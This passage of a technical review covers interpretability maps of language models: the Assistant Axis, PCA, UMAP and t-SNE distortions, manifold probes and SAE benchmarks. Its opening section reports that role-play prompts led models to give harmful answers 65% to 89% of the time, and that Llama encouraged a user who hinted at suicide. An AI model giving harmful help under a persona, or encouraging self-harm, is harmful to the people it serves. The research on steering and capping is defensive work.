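To test this, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the residual stream while the models wrote. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as "lawyer" and "debugger", which the models normally play while calling themselves AI. When pushed away from the Assistant, the models dropped their AI identity more often. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Under a stronger push, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

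Steering towards the Assistant had the opposite effect. The team used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, and the models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

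A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far. If h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a chosen minimum, the program replaces h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and h · v is 2, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3v to h, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is already 5 or more, nothing changes. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary.

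The axis also helped explain behaviour that users had not requested. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but moved away from it when a user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide, and capping prevented this.

These experiments confirm the first component much better than the others. Steering with the first component worked about as well as steering with the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues interpreted the remaining components mainly by reading lists of roles, and they say those interpretations still need to be tested with steering experiments.

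### Why choosing the inputs helps

Ning and colleagues averaged over passages, so their PCA plots mostly showed layers and positions. Lu and colleagues also ran PCA on averaged vectors, but they used one layer and averaged over positions and questions, so the remaining differences were between roles.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a model of representations that makes the reasoning precise. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum,

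x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where z is the property of interest, such as the role, ξ is everything else about the input, and the two are independent. The average of x over many inputs with the same z is then

φ(z) + the average of η.

The second term is the same for every z, so subtracting the overall mean removes it. PCA then describes only the differences that come from φ.

Averaging can turn a minor source of variation into the main one. Suppose the role accounts for 1% of the variance between single responses and the other 99% behaves like independent noise. Averaging 1,200 responses divides the variance of the noise by 1,200, from 99% of the original variance to about 0.08%. The role then accounts for 1/1.08, or about 92%, of the variance between the averages. Giving every role the same questions also helps, because the effect of a question largely cancels when one role's average is subtracted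 from another's.

Real responses don't fit these assumptions exactly. A pirate uses different words from a consultant whatever the question, so averaging can't remove that difference. The first component may therefore partly reflect vocabulary or writing style. The steering experiments suggest that it reflects more than style, because a direction that only encoded style would be unlikely to change whether a model gives harmful advice.

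The same problem affects a comparison with Gemma before its training as an assistant. Lu and colleagues found almost the same first three components in that earlier version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to the finished model's. But both versions were processing the same responses, which the finished model had written. Steering the earlier version gave better evidence. When they pushed it towards the Assistant, its continuations of "My job is to" more often described supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

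Because the researchers chose the inputs, the map covers only what they asked about. On 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, the components of the role map explained 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest probably includes the subject and grammar of each response, which the averaging was meant to remove. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. If the models can behave in a way that no role on the list resembles, the map may have no direction for it.

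### Ages, diseases and drugs

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped medical knowledge in five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They wrote sets of prompts about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses, then used UMAP to lay out the vectors each set produced in each layer.

In one of Llama's middle layers, ages from 1 to 100 form a line with a break between 17 and 18, which suggests that the model separates minors from adults. Descriptions of a disease's progression from healthy to dead form a curve that bends back on itself. For Parkinson's disease, some late stages are closer to the healthy state than earlier stages are. In most of the models, drugs cluster more clearly by medical specialty than by how they work in the body.

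The comparison between drug groupings uses the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its group and b the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

so a point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. Marinescu and colleagues calculated it after UMAP had reduced the vectors to 30 dimensions, so any distortion by UMAP also affects the score. UMAP may also be responsible for another result, in which the points for Gemma collapse together in some middle layers and spread out again later. A few outliers had squeezed Ning and colleagues' LLaMA maps in a similar way.

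The team also tried to find which layers matter for each kind of knowledge. They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o rate the damage to the model's answers. They also used activation patching, copying a layer's outputs from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measuring how far this restored the first prompt's answer. They combined these results with the layouts and a gradient-based measure. In Llama, which has 80 layers, layers 0 to 5 seem to matter most for age and layers 15 to 45 for drugs. The results for doses were less clear.

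The interventions therefore support the rough locations, but they don't test the shapes. Nobody has shown that the break makes Llama handle 17- and 18-year-old patients differently, or that the bend in the disease curves causes mistakes.

### Curves in activation space

Ages, dates and places vary continuously, so their vectors may lie along a curve or surface (a manifold). PCA describes a manifold well only if it is fairly straight or flat, so it may not give a simple picture even when researchers choose which property of the inputs varies. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for over 90% of the variance when the inputs differ in how deeply brackets are nested or in which column of a table a value belongs to. When the inputs differ in the size of a number, the first component accounts for only 40% to 62%, and the plots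 show no clear order from small to large.

PCA can also miss a manifold when something else varies more. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead start with a guess about the shape and measure how well it fits. For calendar dates, the guess might be a circle. Write each date as a number y between 0 and 1. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two dates is

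d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Dates half a year apart have δ = 0.5 and d = 2, the full width of the circle, while 31 December and 1 January have a distance of zero. If the dates were on a straight line, those two days would be as far apart as possible. The method then finds the projection W of the activation vectors that minimises

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, a program might find a circle by chance, so the team checks the fit on vectors that it did not use to find the projection.

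The prompts described three people and asked, for example, who was the first to take a bus. In all three main models, a circle fitted the dates best. When the question was who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best. The models apparently arrange the same dates differently depending on the task. The scores for competing shapes were often close, so the team used statistical tests before preferring one.

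Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise to the activations in the manifold's dimensions made the models worse at answering, while the same amount of noise in random dimensions had almost no effect. This shows that the models use information in those dimensions, but they may not rely on the circular shape.

Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, doesn't require guessing the shape. It takes activation vectors labelled with a known value, such as a song's release year, and looks for functions of that value that a linear formula can predict from the vectors. It then works out the direction in which the model represents each function. Together, the functions and directions describe a curve.

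Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The resulting features roughly separated the decades, and many of the place features matched individual states. The data contained only dates and coordinates, not decades or states.

Modell tested the curve of years on 1,400 works that the probe had not trained on, by adding the curve's vector for a chosen year to the last token of each title and having the model complete a sentence about the release date. This made the model more likely to give a year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and disappeared by layer 20, perhaps because the model has already passed the date on to other tokens by then. Modell reports "some success" with this steering, which depended heavily on the target year.

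Goodfire showed why the shape can matter for steering, using a small model that predicts the next frame of a video game in which a car drives around a valley. The vectors for the car's position form a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the picture or made the car jump. This is clear evidence for that model, but the model has one simple property to represent and does not process language.

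### A map of sensitivities

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses tokens from ordinary text rather than specially written inputs. Each point is a list of susceptibilities rather than an activation vector. The susceptibilities describe how each part of the model affects its prediction of a particular token.

The loss on a token is high when the model gave it a low probability. To measure the susceptibility of an attention head, the method makes many small random changes to the head's weights. For each change it records the rise in the model's average loss, ΔL, and the loss on the chosen token, ℓ, compared with the average loss L. The susceptibility is

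χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance. If the changes that harm the model most in general harm this token even more, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. If χ is positive, the head seems to work against it.

The model had only 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, so every token had a list of 16 numbers. Both layers contribute to the same list, so layers can't appear as separate regions on the map the way they did for Ning and colleagues.

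UMAP arranged the tokens in a long, thin shape because the first principal component accounted for most of the variance, 99% early in training and 95% at the end. This component measures whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. Within the shape, word beginnings, word endings, numbers, brackets and other kinds of tokens formed bands.

The team already knew that this model had an induction circuit, which predicts that a sequence seen earlier in the text will repeat. If "the cat" has already appeared, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". As the circuit developed during training, the shape on the map grew thicker and repeated sequences moved to one side. This was a useful check, since the map could have failed to show the circuit.

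They then looked for other large changes and noticed a fin of spaces and line breaks growing out of the shape. Tokens further out on the fin had more spaces before them, up to several hundred. The average susceptibilities, which don't depend on UMAP, also changed with the number of preceding spaces. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has some way of counting spaces, which nobody had noticed before. Three more models, trained from different random starting points, produced similar maps.

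A map of chosen inputs could easily miss a discovery like this, because few people would think to include runs of spaces. But Wang and colleagues can't yet fully explain how the counting works. The fin is also probably larger partly because the model has a reduced vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens. It is not yet known whether such maps are useful for larger models.

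## Can a two-dimensional layout be trusted?

Wang and colleagues checked the fin of spaces in their UMAP layout against averages that don't depend on UMAP. This check was warranted because a layout can hide structure in the vectors or show structure that isn't there. Whether the model uses that structure can't be determined by measuring the layout.

### Why a plane has too little room

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can.

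A plane also limits how many near neighbours a point can have that are not near each other. At most five points can be closer than a distance r to a central point while staying at least r away from each other. In 4,096 dimensions, thousands can. If one point lies the same distance from the centre along each perpendicular direction, every two of these points are √2, or about 1.4, times that distance apart. A program that draws all these points on a page must place some of them too far from the centre or too close to each other.

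Snoeck, Bergam and Verma proved a general version in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (2025). They represent data as a graph that links neighbours. For almost every graph of n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and everything else further away grows at least in proportion to log n. With enough points, any two-dimensional picture of such a graph must get some neighbours wrong, whatever the algorithm. Most possible graphs are random, though, and some simple ones, such as chains and rings, fit easily in a plane. The theorem doesn't give the amount of error in a particular picture, so researchers have to measure it.

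### Two measures, worked by hand

One measure is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that survive in the layout. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, define it as

Q(k) = average over all points i of |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k,

where Vᵢ is the set of point i's k nearest neighbours among the original vectors and Lᵢ is the same set in the layout. A random layout of n points scores about k/(n − 1).

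Trustworthiness, which Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski introduced in 2001, penalises false neighbours by how far away they really are:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i, j) − k).

The sum covers every pair in which j is one of i's k nearest neighbours in the layout but not in the original data. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour in the original data, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. For k below n/2, the score runs from 0 to 1.

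Take five points in a plane: A (0, 0), B (2, 6), C (6, 0), D (8, 0) and E (9, −20). Flatten them onto a line by keeping only the first coordinate, which puts them at 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9. With k = 1:

| Point | True nearest neighbour | Nearest in the layout | Its true rank | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| C | D | D | 1 | 0 |
| D | C | E | 4 | 3 |
| E | D | D | 1 | 0 |

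The layout preserves three of the five nearest neighbours, so Q(1) is 0.6, compared with 0.25 by chance. The penalties add up to 4, so T(1) = 1 − (2/30) × 4, or about 0.73. The penalty is small for A's error, because B is nearly as close to A as C is, and large for D's. Neither measure uses distances. E is at least 20 units from every other point, but its row has no penalty because D really is its nearest neighbour.

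### How many neighbours survive

De Bodt and colleagues computed Q(10) for several methods on four datasets:

| Data | Points | t-SNE | UMAP | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs | 485,900 | 26% | 8% | under 1% |
| Mouse brain cells | 23,800 | 46% | 25% | 2% |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 20,300 | 38% | 21% | 2% |
| Human genomes | 3,450 | 20% | 14% | 4% |

Even t-SNE, the best method by this measure, lost more than half of the neighbours in every dataset. But the Wikipedia layouts from both t-SNE and UMAP had recognisable regions for topics such as video games and mathematics. Both findings can hold because a paragraph about algebra can lose all ten of its nearest neighbours and still be surrounded by thousands of other paragraphs about mathematics.

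### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a t-SNE picture can't reveal how distinct its clusters are. The reason lies in the first step of the algorithm, which turns the distance d between points i and j into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²).

Adding the same number C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines t-SNE's probabilities by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, so t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture.

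Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated, falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues did this with real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, producing an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. In the UMAP plot, the clusters moved but still looked distinct.

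This insensitivity can be useful because random noise in thousands of dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can still show the weaker pattern underneath. The order of the distances is also the same in the impostor, so the groups in the picture aren't invented, but the picture exaggerates the gap between them.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, t-SNE can't place a point further from the others than about 3.3 times the width of the area they cover, however extreme the point really is. In practice the gap was usually far smaller. When they plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

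### The dispute in biology

Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells routinely lay out the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that nobody knows which properties of the data such a picture will preserve, and that striking features, including clusters and the connections between them, can be arbitrary distortions. They compared making these pictures to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

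Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that Chari and Pachter had used inadequate measures of quality. They conceded that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances. But they measured how well the layouts preserve neighbourhoods and known classes of cells, and found that the layouts can still contain biologically relevant information.

The two sides disagree more about what the pictures are for than about the distortion. The defenders' case is strongest where biologists already know many of the cell types and can check the clusters against them. Nobody has an equivalent list of the categories a language model uses.

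De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor Leland McInnes, also defend layouts as a way to find hypotheses, catch data errors and present results. But they advise against using a layout as evidence for a definitive claim or running further analysis on the two-dimensional positions.

### What a reader can conclude

Researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP to judge distances or densities, which neither method preserves. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, a review of 136 papers on software for exploring data visually. Two coders recorded which method each paper used, for what task and why. They then compared the tasks with earlier benchmarks and user studies of what each method preserves. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. In about 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice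 of method. In interviews, several researchers described t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

Few papers reported their settings, so the review judged methods as a whole, and some of the layouts it counts as misuse may have been adequate. But tools for machine learning show a similar lack of caution. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) found that 16 (31%) of the visualization papers it reviewed used projections such as t-SNE, while only two papers seemed to acknowledge their limitations.

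For t-SNE and UMAP, these findings support the following readings:

| In the layout | Among the original vectors |
|---|---|
| Two points are side by side | They may be neighbours, which is easy to check |
| Points form a clump | They may form a cluster, but perhaps a weak one |
| Two clumps are far apart | They aren't necessarily very different |
| One clump is larger or looser | Its vectors aren't necessarily more varied |
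| The space between clumps is empty | Intermediate cases may still exist |

The last row matters for genomes because, as De Bodt and colleagues point out, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a passage that is half recipe and half travel diary could end up among the recipes.

Jeon and colleagues recommend comparing clusters with PCA or with multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all distances. This works less well for text. Distances in the PCA plot had a correlation of 0.92 with the original distances for the mouse data, but only 0.32 for the Wikipedia paragraphs, because the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. Multidimensional scaling reached 0.63 for the paragraphs, but its plot showed no useful structure.

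Jeon and colleagues also rate t-SNE as suitable for spotting outliers, based on a user study. This rating conflicts with the fraud example. Perhaps t-SNE can separate mild outliers from a cluster but hides how extreme the worst ones are.

### An alternative for SAE features

Yan, Liu and colleagues at the University of Utah and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised the same objections to UMAP maps of SAE features in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025). They argue that such maps separate similar features and cluster dissimilar ones. They also doubt that every feature is worth plotting, since many are low quality. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts, such as animals and foods, and retrieves the features of Gemma 2 2B whose labels resemble them.

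It then draws a graph with a method called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick a feature and group it with every other feature within that radius. This group is a ball.
3. Pick a feature that no ball covers yet, and repeat until every feature is in at least one ball.
4. Draw one node for each ball, and link two nodes if their balls share a feature.

With a radius of 7, the five points from the earlier example give the balls {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {E}. The first two are linked because they share C, and E is on its own. The flattened layout had put E right next to D.

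In the middle layers of Gemma, UMAP showed two large clusters of features for everyday objects, while ball mapper showed many smaller ones. The ball mapper graph put three features about music albums in one node. Two of them were true nearest neighbours, but UMAP had distorted how close they were. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

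The graph's main advantage is that it draws links, so a reader can see that two nodes are related even when they are far apart on the screen. The graph still depends on the chosen radius, and a large graph would be as cluttered as a large scatter plot. Yan and colleagues give examples of UMAP's errors but no count. They keep a UMAP view beside the graph, and one of the graph's two arrangements takes its positions from UMAP.

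### Checking a layout

Wang and colleagues kept UMAP but relied only on large patterns that depend on which points are near each other. They note that it also tends to draw data as evenly dense when they aren't. Anyone who wants to rely on a layout can test it in four steps:

1. **Repeat it with new random seeds.** Ignore anything that appears in only some runs, like the outliers in the LLaMA maps.
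2. **Vary the settings.** Change the number of neighbours or the perplexity, which can alter the picture, as Carter and colleagues warned about their atlases.
3. **Measure neighbours in the original space.** Compute Q(k) and trustworthiness, for each region as well as for the whole layout. If a clump matters, calculate its silhouette score from the full-length vectors.
4. **Compare it with shuffled data.** Shuffle each dimension's values separately among the vectors, which keeps the values but destroys the relationships between dimensions. If the same procedure still produces similar clumps, they are not evidence of structure.

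Repeating the run doesn't catch every misleading layout. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some layouts change from run to run, while others are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. Comparing a layout with one made from shuffled data can reveal when a stable layout is fitting noise.

### Is text harder to lay out than images?

The proofs apply to vectors of any origin, and researchers make the same complaints about layouts of image classifiers. *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) examines classes in the original space, without a layout. For each image, it ranks the other images by distance and records the position of the nearest one from a different class. A class forms a compact cluster if most of its images have high numbers, and is broken into pieces if most have low numbers. This check needs class labels,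 which ImageNet provides and ordinary text doesn't.

De Bodt and colleagues' results don't show that text is harder to lay out in two dimensions. UMAP preserved the fewest neighbours on the Wikipedia paragraphs, but that dataset was 20 times larger than any of the others, and a point's ten nearest neighbours are harder to preserve among half a million candidates. t-SNE did worse on the genomes than on the text. The study included no images, and its text vectors represented whole paragraphs, not tokens inside a language model.

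Two-dimensional layouts of text vectors may be unreliable. De Bodt and colleagues found that distances between the Wikipedia vectors tended to be similar, and Bergam and colleagues proved that when all distances are nearly equal, tiny changes can produce completely different t-SNE pictures. Bergam and colleagues also laid out RoBERTa vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 vectors designed to disrupt the layout halved the topics' silhouette score, a measure of how well they separate, although adding 1,100 distant outliers did no harm. Ordinary text may not produce anything like those 220 vectors, and image vectors could have the same weaknesses.

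The clearer difference is that people can notice mistakes more easily in a map of images than in a map of text. A wheel among dogs' heads stands out at once in an activation atlas, but someone has to read the passages in a text map to find one that doesn't belong. Quantitative checks therefore matter more for text maps.

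## How is a map tested against the model and its users?

Researchers need separate tests for a map's faithfulness and its usefulness, because a map can preserve every neighbour and still leave out something the model relies on, or include everything important and still not help its users. To measure faithfulness, they can put the simplified vectors back into the model and check whether it still behaves the same way. To measure usefulness, they can give people the map and check whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour or find a fault in it.

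### A summary that works only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured faithfulness on a task with known right answers. They trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so after "([" the only closing bracket allowed is "]".

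Each model had two layers, with one attention head in each. A head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and a token takes most of its information from tokens whose keys have a large dot product with its query. The head in the first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each token was. The head in the second layer then attended to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.

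The team collected the second head's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. The first kept only the directions along which the vectors had the greatest total squared length, which is PCA without subtracting the mean. The second grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the nearest cluster centre. The team then ran the model with the simplified vectors and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

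With only four directions left, the model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions failed at nesting depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

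The strongest directions seem to represent whether a token's depth is odd or even, and the exact depth less precisely. That is enough to identify the depth if the nesting never goes beyond two levels, but with three levels, an odd depth could be 1 or 3. When the simplified models were wrong, they usually attended to a bracket whose depth differed from the correct one by an even number.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. The team tried a version in which each token takes information only from the token with the highest score. It matched the original except on the deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate.

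Friedman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of code. They trained these models on about 200,000 Java functions with at most three levels of brackets and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models' predictions matched the originals' more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference to how often they matched, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

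The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head appeared to be part of an induction circuit, which copies earlier sequences. When the team cut that head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. On a third task, translating simple instructions into commands, the team found a small gap for longer sequences and none for a new verb.

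Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the directions to more varied data might help, but PCA could still drop low-variance directions that matter for unusual inputs. They used tiny models and simplified the vectors inside attention heads, not a whole residual stream. Their experiments therefore show that a summary that looks faithful can fail on new inputs, but not how often this happens in large models.

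The risk is probably greater for language models than for image classifiers. A sample of ImageNet photographs resembles most of what a classifier was built to sort, although it can also receive strange pictures, such as a whale with a baseball pasted on it. People send chatbots questions in dozens of languages, broken code, role-play and prompts written to trick them. A million tokens of ordinary text include little of this, and an auditor may care most about the unusual cases. A mapmaker can at least fit the components to one kind of text, such as news, and check how well they reproduce the model's behaviour on another, such as code.

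### How PCA compares with other methods

PCA preserves less of a language model's vectors than an SAE does with the same number of coefficients. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two on nine models, with 64 coefficients for each method in addition to the first principal component. The table shows the share of variance that each method leaves unexplained in four of the models.

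| Model | PCA, same 64 components for every token | PCA, best 64 for each token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |

An SAE chooses different dictionary entries for each token, so in the middle column PCA also chooses its components token by token. This closes less than half of the gap between PCA and the SAE in all four models. Most of the SAE's advantage therefore comes from its dictionary, which has far more directions to choose from.

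These figures describe the vectors but don't show whether a direction matches a concept or affects what the model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AxBench*. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses. Each method found a direction for the concept from these examples or from its own training.

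The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Some of the texts without the concept contained a related word in a different sense. For steering, the team added the direction to Gemma's activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a rating of zero on any scale makes the score zero.

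| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Average with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

PCA does badly here, but this hardly tests a global map, because the "PCA" direction is the first component of the 72 responses that include one concept. Since they all include it, they may differ most in something else, such as length or topic. Counting words scores high, which suggests that much of the detection test depends on vocabulary.

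The two SAE rows show how much labels matter for detection. Choosing a feature by its behaviour on the examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels help with steering too. They matched SAE features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches that also seemed likely to affect the output. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. Because they selected promising features, the result may not hold for typical ones. It also means that a region of a map could fail a steering test because its label is wrong, even if its direction is sound.

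*SAEBench* (2025) comes closer to testing a global PCA, since it fits one PCA to 200 million activation vectors and scores its components alongside SAE entries. But it keeps every component, so PCA rebuilds each vector perfectly, using about as many coefficients as the layer has dimensions. The comparison therefore can't show how good a short summary would be. The benchmark measures quality indirectly, in six ways according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One of them tests whether a classifier can recognise a property such as profession from just a few entries. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the current benchmarks on real language models too noisy to distinguish SAE designs.

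### What an untrained network scores

A method may also score well on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A Llama model wrote a description of each sampled feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature.

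In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. They dropped close to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random network still uses the same embedding each time a word occurs, so its later vectors depend on the word. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and both are easy to describe.

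Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An average score for readable descriptions does not show this difference.

A map of an untrained model could have tidy regions with sensible labels, because the model's representations still carry information about the input words. Shuffling the values within each dimension is a good check for layouts in general, but it wouldn't reveal this problem because it also destroys the information about words. A better control is to make the same map from a copy of the model with random weights and largely discount regions that appear in both maps.

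*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this SAE did nearly as well as a normal one. Its descriptions scored 0.88 against 0.90, and it explained 79% of the variance against 85%.

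That version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the SAE can still learn a lot within this limit. When the team fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance.

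The team also tested causal editing. In a typical edit, they replaced some of the SAE's weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there. Normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learned directions did better, but random ones did well enough that a successful edit is weak evidence on its own. A program learns which weights to swap, and with 73,728 entries to choose from, it can probably build a useful edit from random directions.

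Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Do the pictures help people?

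Researchers made icons for image networks for years before anyone measured how much they helped. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images optimised to activate one unit of InceptionV1 as strongly as possible. A unit here is one neuron, averaged over all its positions in the image. Atlas icons come from a similar search that targets an average activation vector instead of a single unit.

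Participants saw examples of what a unit responded to, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs that strongly activated the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with example photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

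Synthetic images might still be better at isolating the cause of a unit's response. If dogs' eyes always appear with dogs' faces, photographs can't show which of the two a unit detects, but an optimised image might contain only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by making two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asking participants which version activated the unit more. Participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples.

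*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the choice between two photographs to 767 units in nine vision models, with more than 1,900 participants. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The original task was very easy because the two photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the study used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and real photographs became much less helpful.

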